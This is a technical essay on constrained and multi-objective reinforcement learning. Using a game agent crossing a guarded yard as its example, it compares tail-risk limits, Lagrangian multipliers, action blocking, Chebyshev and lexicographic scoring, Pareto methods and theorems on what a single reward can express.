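A limit on an average permits some very bad runs. Suppose the designer allows 25 exposed steps per run, and an agent has none in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. These figures adapt an example from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. Whether the agent passes depends on the kind of limit:

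| Kind of limit | Requirement | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of at most 25 | 10, passes |
| Chance | At most 5% of runs above 25 | 10%, fails |
| Bad tail | Worst tenth of runs average at most 25 | 100, fails |
| Every run | No run above 25 | Ten runs above, fails |

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share of runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits CVaR instead of the ordinary average. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR limit to a quantity measured at each step, such as speed, so that the limit also restrains bad moments within runs.

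A tail limit adds little for detection, which either happens in a run or doesn't. Requiring a detection rate of at most 40% in the worst tenth of runs is the same as requiring at most 4% overall. A more important question in the yard is whether the 40% limit applies to the average risk across runs or to the risk on each run. The best mixture meets the limit on average, but in seven runs out of eleven the agent takes the open route, which has a 60% chance of detection. A designer who wants no run to carry more than a 40% risk has to rule out that route.

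Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of policies trained with ordinary average limits. On one task, a simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards with a cost of at most 25 per run:

| Algorithm | Task score | Average cost | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO restricts each policy update to keep the cost within the limit. Of the five algorithms tried here, only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, but it barely did the task, and its worst tenth of runs had a cost more than five times the limit. Across three navigation tasks, the cost in the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

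Short training probably explains part of this, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with a multiplier on the same task for 35 million steps and reached a score of 22.8 at an average cost of 25.5. They report only averages, so their results don't show whether longer training also shrinks the tail.

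Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, including limits on the tail itself, but the task score fell towards zero while the worst tenth of runs still had costs above 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still scored well. They suggest that the tail can be controlled only when the agent can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. However, all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results. Crossing a guarded yard is more like the navigation tasks.

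To keep every run within a limit, the agent must be able to observe how much of its allowance it has used. *Saute RL* (2022) puts the remaining allowance in the state. On a car-driving task, its average cost during training was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for an ordinary multiplier method, with similar task scores. At least 99% of runs had no cost, so the rest must have averaged 22 or more. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of this idea on their navigation task, and none kept the tail within the limit.

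### Forbidden actions

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, also add the accumulated cost to the state, and subtract a penalty from the reward of any run that exceeds the limit. They prove that with an infinite penalty, the best policy keeps every run within the limit, if any policy can. A large enough finite penalty guarantees that the best policy meets the limit on average, but that policy may be more cautious than the limit requires. They illustrate the need for a strict limit with an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station.

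In software, hard exclusion has the effect of an infinite penalty because it removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. The penalty in the cleaning gridworld reduced the reward for covering dirt with the rug, but the robot could still do it. Hard exclusion would have made that action unavailable, even early in training.

Hard exclusion also solves the problem of the modified hedge. If the software blocks the open ground, the agent can take only the hedge or the tunnel, and a penalty of 1 per step is enough to make it choose the hedge. The designer needs no stealth weight, and the agent doesn't have to randomise.

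This works only if the designer knows in advance which actions to block. In the yard, the designer must know that the open route carries a 60% risk, but on a new map the agent may have to learn that risk itself. The rule also has to account for later moves, as the software in Theile and colleagues' drone study did, or the agent may enter a passage where every remaining action is forbidden. Blocking actions does not remove chance, so an agent confined to the hedge is still noticed on 37% of runs.

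### Oscillation and missed limits

Even when some weight produces the right behaviour, the multiplier can overshoot it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps rising while the agent breaks the limit and peaks just as the agent complies. The agent then becomes far too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. Slow learning makes the swings larger. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary learner changed its behaviour about 8,000 updates after the multiplier crossed the threshold.

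Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the constrained quantity is changing. These terms dampen the swings, but they could not make a deterministic learner settle in the modified yard, because no multiplier value makes it choose a route with a detection chance of exactly 0.40.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents broke the limit while training on two simulated driving tasks. PPO broke it 68% of the time on one task and 81% on the other with the plain update, and 62% and 72% with the damped update. The paper's own method, which estimates disturbances and starts from a loose limit that gradually tightens, lowered these figures to 42% and 47%. Even the paper's best combination, which used a different learning algorithm,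 was over the limit about 30% of the time. Violations during training hardly matter for a game character trained in simulation, but they would matter for a robot learning on real ground.

Giving each state its own multiplier would let a designer be strict near guards and lenient elsewhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), per-state multipliers make the oscillation worse, partly because the neural network that stores them spreads high penalties from dangerous places to safe ones nearby. The paper's remedy includes a penalty that reacts immediately to a violation.

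Trained agents may also exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, with two limits per task. The final average cost was over the limit in 4 of the 16 cases with the plain update, 7 with a damped update and 7 with the best fixed multiplier they had found. Neither update was best in every case, but the plain one never exceeded the limit by more than 11%, while the damped one, which they ran with a single setting, once reached nearly three times the limit.

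Sometimes no acceptable policy meets the limit. If the designer of the modified yard asks for a 3% chance of detection, even the tunnel exceeds the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising. Suppose the agent can also hide until a time limit of 100 steps. Once the multiplier passes 1,520, hiding scores better than the tunnel, and the agent can meet the 3% limit by taking the tunnel on 60% of runs and hiding instead of crossing on the rest. Adding a success constraint makes the problem impossible again, but the designer can at least tell that something is wrong because the multipliers never stop rising.

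The designer also still has to choose the limit, and the right one is hard to guess. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 10 with the plain update, the score on one navigation task fell from 22.8 to 6.6, while on another it did not fall. In the modified yard, lowering the limit from 37% to 36% makes a deterministic agent switch from the 16-step hedge route to the 24-step tunnel route.

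## Non-linear scores, priority rules and sets of policies

With a weighted sum, a large enough saving in steps can make up for any rise in the chance of detection. Other scoring rules limit this trade-off. In the modified yard, the hedge has a 0.37 chance of detection, and no weights on steps and detection favour it. Some of the other rules do select it.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, so a low score is good. The ideal point combines the best value of every objective, even if no policy can reach them all at once. In the yard, it can be 10 steps, the length of the quickest route, with no chance of detection. The score is then

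max(steps − 10, w × chance of detection)

With w = 25, the hedge scores best:

| Route | Extra steps | 25 × chance of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Hedge | 6 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Tunnel | 14 | 1.25 | 14.00 |

The open route and the tunnel each do well on one objective and badly on the other, and the maximum counts only the bad one. The hedge stays best for any w between 10 and 37.8. On the chart of steps against detection, outcomes with equal scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can touch points inside a dent in the Pareto front.

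The maximum also stays the same when the smaller shortfall shrinks. If a short cut reduced the hedge route to 12 steps at the same risk, its score would still be 9.25, so the agent would have no reason to take the short cut. Shah and Jeewa note that the method may not converge to a Pareto-optimal policy.

The smooth version replaces the maximum of two weighted shortfalls a and b with τ log(exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ)), where τ sets the amount of smoothing. With τ = 1, the hedge scores 9.29 at 16 steps and 9.25 at 12, so the shortcut now helps slightly. As τ grows, the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum. At w = 25, the open route ranks above the hedge once τ exceeds about 214.

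Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that a fixed Chebyshev score often makes deep reinforcement learning unstable because the training updates vary so much. Their robot-learning method adjusts the smoothing during training, moving towards the sharp maximum while the objectives agree and back towards the smooth version when their updates conflict. In their tests, it found policies in dents that weighted sums could not reach.

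### Thresholded priority rules

A designer may find it easier to rank the objectives than to weight them. Under thresholded lexicographic ordering, the designer lists the objectives in order of importance and gives each one except the last a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't matter. The rule compares two policies on the first objective, counting any value beyond the threshold as equal to it, and moves to the next objective only if the policies tie.

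Suppose stealth comes first in the modified yard, with a threshold of 0.40 on the chance of detection. The open route exceeds the threshold, but the hedge and the tunnel both meet it, so they tie on stealth and the rule picks the hedge because it takes fewer steps. An agent that must commit to one route would make the same choice under a 40% limit. The two approaches differ when no route meets the threshold. At 0.03, the constrained problem has no solution among the three routes, but the priority rule still returns the tunnel, which comes closest.

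Thresholds can also be relative. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast requiring arrival within 30 minutes with requiring a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest possible one. A relative threshold can be dangerous for stealth. If a route's chance of detection may exceed the safest route's by up to 0.35, the limit is 0.40 in the yard but 0.65 on a map where the safest route already carries a 0.30 chance.

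### Why past exposure must enter the state

Q-learning and similar methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. This relationship, the Bellman equation, works only if the best continuation from a given state is the same no matter how the agent got there. A weighted sum has this property because the rewards already collected add the same amount to the total of every continuation.

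Chebyshev scores and thresholds on a run's total do not. Suppose an agent is halfway across a yard after six steps. It can finish by a short path of five steps, three of them exposed, or by a long path of nine steps, none of them exposed.

| Exposed steps so far | Total by the short path | Total by the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 steps, 4 exposed | 15 steps, 1 exposed |
| 3 | 11 steps, 6 exposed | 15 steps, 3 exposed |

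If the designer allows at most four exposed steps, the agent should take the short path in the first case and the long path in the second, even though it is in the same place with the same options. The preferred path also changes under a Chebyshev score that takes the larger of the total steps and three times the exposed steps, where lower is better. The short path scores 12 against the long path's 15 in the first case, and 18 against 15 in the second. If the designer adds steps and exposed steps instead, the short path is better by one point in both cases.

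The agent's state must therefore include its past exposure. Vamplew and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the agent adds the rewards it has already received to its estimate of future rewards, applies the score to the sum and picks the action that scores highest. The extra memory increases the number of states, so a map with 400 positions has 8,400 states if the agent also counts from 0 to 20 exposed steps, and 428,400 if it then adds a count from 0 to 50 elapsed steps.

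Chebyshev scalarisation found only three treasures in Shah and Jeewa's Deep Sea Treasure experiment, possibly in part because their formula scores each action only by its estimated future returns and leaves out the time the submarine has already spent.

Applying the score to each step's reward and summing the results restores the Bellman equation but changes the objective, because a sum of maximums differs from the maximum of the sums. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a smooth Chebyshev score this way to a simulated running robot, and hypervolume was about 19% lower than with a weighted sum. This is little evidence about Chebyshev scores applied to total rewards, especially because the printed formula lacks the minus signs that would make it penalise the largest shortfall.

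### The score of the average and the average of the scores

With a non-linear score, the designer also has to decide whether to score the average outcome of many runs or to score each run and average the results. With w = 25, a run along the hedge scores 6 if the agent escapes notice and 25 if a guard detects it, so the average score is 0.63 × 6 + 0.37 × 25 = 13.03, whereas scoring the hedge's average outcome gives 9.25.

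| Policy | Score of the average outcome | Average score of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Hedge | 9.25 | 13.03 |
| Tunnel | 14.00 | 14.55 |
| Fair coin between open and tunnel | 8.13 | 14.78 |

The coin toss has the best score in the first column because its average outcome, 17 steps and a 0.325 chance of detection, is balanced. In the second column the hedge is best, and the coin toss scores no better than the average of the two routes it mixes. So Chebyshev scalarisation selects the coin toss only if the agent may randomise and the designer scores the average outcome. Otherwise it selects the hedge.

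Researchers call the first criterion the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first with a commuter, who may accept a rare slow day in exchange for a shorter average journey. The second suits a patient who will have a treatment only once and cares about the result of that one treatment.

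Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the second criterion if the state records the steps taken and whether detection has happened, and the agent receives the negated score as a single reward at the end of the run. It cannot handle the first criterion, the score of the average, whatever the agent remembers. Any expected reward values a coin toss between two options at the average of their values, but the score of the average ranks this coin toss above both options. That preference violates the independence axiom in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

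### Random transitions and dominated plans

Remembering past rewards is not enough when chance affects where the agent ends up and the designer cares about the average over many runs. Vamplew and colleagues showed this with the spaceship delivery task and its 88% success threshold. The best single plan takes the quicker path out and the safe path back, averaging 14.5 units of time.

A Q-learning agent with a thresholded priority rule makes its choices backwards, starting with the return leg. On arrival at the second planet it has earned no success reward yet, whichever way it came. From there, the teleporter succeeds 85% of the time and fails the threshold. The quicker path, at 90%, and the safe path, at 100%, both pass, so the agent picks the quicker one. With that choice fixed, the outward leg has these values:

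| Outward leg | Chance of overall success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Quicker path | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| Teleporter | 0.765 | 6.7 |

Only the safe path meets the threshold, so the agent goes out slowly and comes back quickly. This plan succeeds exactly as often as the best one but takes 5.4 units longer. The agent has learned a dominated policy because, at the second planet, it ignores the runs that failed on the way there. A stealth agent makes the same mistake if, after crossing half the yard unseen, it acts as if it still has the full 40% allowance for the whole crossing. It must then be overcautious in the first half to make up for the risk it will take in the second.

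Ding and colleagues tested several repairs, with 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes for each.

| Method | Best plan | Dominated plan | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Q-learning method | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Added penalty for failure | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Added penalty, with an extra stop on the route | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| MOSS (uses statistics from all episodes) | 15 | 0 | 5 |

Noise causes some of these failures. Near a threshold, a small error in an estimated success rate can turn a pass into a fail and lead the agent to a very different plan. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which steadies the estimates, the original method chose the dominated plan in all 20 runs. This means the method failed mainly because it makes decisions locally, and the single success was luck.

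The second method subtracts 1 from the success objective when a mission fails and adjusts the threshold to match. The algorithm carries forward the expected reward of past actions, so an agent that took the quicker path out arrives at the second planet with a running total of −0.1 and chooses the safe path back. With a falling learning rate, this worked in all 20 runs, but the result depended on the layout. When the researchers added a stop between the choice of the quicker path and the possible failure, the agent again arrived at the second planet with a total of zero, and no run found the best plan.

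MOSS estimates how often the agent reaches each state and how much reward it earns in episodes that don't reach that state. It uses both estimates to evaluate each action by its effect on the average over all episodes. The five runs that didn't find the best plan ended with plans that had an 85% success rate, below the threshold.

An agent can also avoid local decisions by choosing a whole plan at the start. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) found that this approach converges to the right plan but does not scale to more complex problems. The spaceship problem has nine possible plans, but a task with ten decisions and three choices at each has 59,049.

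Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly, without learning the value of each action. Their algorithm changes the policy to improve the most important objective still below its threshold, but only in ways that do not harm more important ones. They also observe that a designer can solve a thresholded priority problem as a series of constrained problems, adding one requirement at a time in order of importance until no policy can meet them all.

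### Leaving the choice until after training

A designer who doesn't yet know how much speed to give up can train for a range of trade-offs and choose later. Pareto Q-learning does this by keeping every undominated outcome for each action in each state. At the start of the modified yard, it would keep the outcomes of all three routes, (10, 0.60), (16, 0.37) and (24, 0.05), and the designer could pick the hedge.

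In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, Pareto Q-learning reached its final set of treasures after about 60,000 steps of a single training run. The weighted-sum and Chebyshev methods took 150,000 steps to level off for each of 11 weightings, or 1.65 million steps in total, and found far fewer treasures.

However, the stored sets can grow very quickly. If a crossing has ten junctions, each with a quick option and a safe one, up to 1,024 combinations can be undominated, and with twenty junctions the maximum exceeds a million. Vamplew and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks are poorly suited to sets whose size varies from state to state. They add that, when transitions are random, an agent using existing algorithms cannot always determine which action leads towards the outcome the designer picked.

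A weight-conditioned network replaces a stored set of policies with a single neural network that receives the weights along with the state. It trains under many weightings, so the designer can change the trade-off afterwards without retraining. *gTLO* cites an early study by Castelletti and colleagues in which one shared learner needed less data than separate learners when the designer wanted policies for more than five weightings.

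Most of these networks, including D³PO, combine the objectives with a weighted sum, so they have the same limits as any weighted sum. In the modified yard, such a network takes the open route for some weights and the tunnel for others, but no weights make the hedge its best choice. *gTLO* gives the network thresholds instead of weights, which lets it represent policies in dents.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use the smooth Chebyshev score. For finite problems with randomised policies, they prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one best average outcome, and that every Pareto-optimal outcome is the best one for some choice of weights. The best outcome also changes gradually with the weights, as long as no weight gets close to zero. A weighted sum has no single best outcome at a tie, because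 every mixture of the open route and the tunnel scores the same.

In each round, their algorithm calculates how much a small improvement in each objective would raise the score, then uses those numbers as temporary weights in a weighted sum. A penalty for departing from the previous policy stops the agent from jumping between extremes. After k rounds, the remaining gap in the score is at most proportional to 1/k. This guarantee does not cover their neural-network version, which must also estimate the ideal point from data, but that version had the best average hypervolume rank on eight standard tasks.

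This method still wouldn't select the hedge, because it scores average outcomes and lets the agent randomise. With w = 25 and very little smoothing, the best policy in the modified yard takes the tunnel on 54% of runs and the open route on the rest, averaging 17.6 steps with a 0.30 chance of detection. These averages are a well-defined compromise, but each run is still either a dash or a long detour.

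These networks can be unreliable on harder problems. Jiang and colleagues compared four of them on their city-resource problems, and Pareto Set Learning covered the most hypervolume on 10 of 16 problems. On one problem with five objectives, it covered 99% of the true front's hypervolume, but only 22% of the outcomes it produced were undominated by its other outcomes. A designer who entered a single set of weights would probably have received a policy that another policy from the same network beat on at least one objective and at least matched on the rest. On the hardest five-objective problem, no method covered more than 30% of the true front's hypervolume.

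A network may also fail to respond to the objective weights it is given. Jiang and colleagues measured whether raising the weight on an objective improved the result for that objective, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is no correlation. On one very large problem, their best network covered four times the hypervolume of a simpler one but scored 0.54 on this measure, while the simpler one scored 0.82.

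### Whether one reward is enough

These alternatives bear on other researchers' dispute with David Silver and his three co-authors, who proposed in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. The four treated reward as a single number and regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a general solution would also cover.

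*Scalar reward is not enough* reverses the last point by arguing that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists is more general. The reply also argues that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when priorities change. This is a practical advantage even for a designer who wants a weighted sum, but it does not show that a single reward cannot express the goal.

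The reply's stronger argument is that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict priority for stealth over speed. Whether this is true depends on which policies the designer needs to rank. If the only options are the three routes of the modified yard, a weight of 30 gives the same ranking as strict priority, with the tunnel first, the hedge second and the open route last. If the agent may also randomise, one policy can be slightly riskier than another but several steps faster. For any finite weight, there is some pair like this in which the weighted sum ranks the faster policy higher, although strict priority ranks the safer one higher.

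Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. If a single reward with the same states, actions and discount factor ranks all policies, including randomised ones, as the rule does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no weighted sum reproduces a rule's ranking, no single reward of this kind can.

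The theorem rules out most of the scores in this section:

| Rule | When a single reward can reproduce its ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Only if at most one reward matters, because the others are constant or rank policies in the same or exactly the opposite order |
| Score of the worst objective | Only if the same reward is the lowest for every policy |
| Threshold on one reward, then maximise another | Only if no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or both rewards rank policies identically |

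A 40% threshold on detection in the yard meets none of the conditions in the last row, because some policies pass and others fail, and the policies rank differently by steps than by detection.

A second theorem limits the attitudes to risk that a reward can express. If two rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. A designer therefore cannot generally rewrite a reward so that each further loss counts for more than the last. Skalse and Abate note that such a reward can exist in tree-shaped environments, but writing it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. The theorem also does not cover states that include a count of past steps, which is why an extra penalty after the sixteenth step could select the hedge.

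They also examine instructions about what the agent must be able to do, such as return to the start at any time. A stealth designer, for example, might want the agent always to have cover within reach. An ordinary reward can express this on a single known map if the designer works out which positions qualify, but except in trivial cases, no single reward can express it on every map.

### A reward written for the hedge

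Skalse and Abate's theorems require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. It is easier to design a reward that only has to make the right policy optimal. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, they give a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other, which makes it the only optimal policy. No reward can do this for a randomised policy, because if mixing two actions is optimal, each action is also optimal on its own.

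A single reward can teach the agent to take the modified hedge route, although no weights on steps and detection can. For example, a designer could subtract 1 for every move that leaves the route. But this reward doesn't measure speed or stealth. The designer has already compared the routes and is using the reward to tell the agent which one to take, much as the expert did with rules in Mendonça's stealth game.

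The difference matters when the map changes. Suppose every route in the modified yard doubles in length and the chances of detection stay the same. A Chebyshev score with w = 25, measured from the new shortest route of 20 steps, gives 15 for the open route, 12 for the hedge and 28 for the tunnel, so it still selects the hedge. A detection threshold of 0.40 also selects the hedge. However, the reward written for the old hedge route refers to squares that may now lie in the open, and the designer has to find the right route again before writing a new reward.
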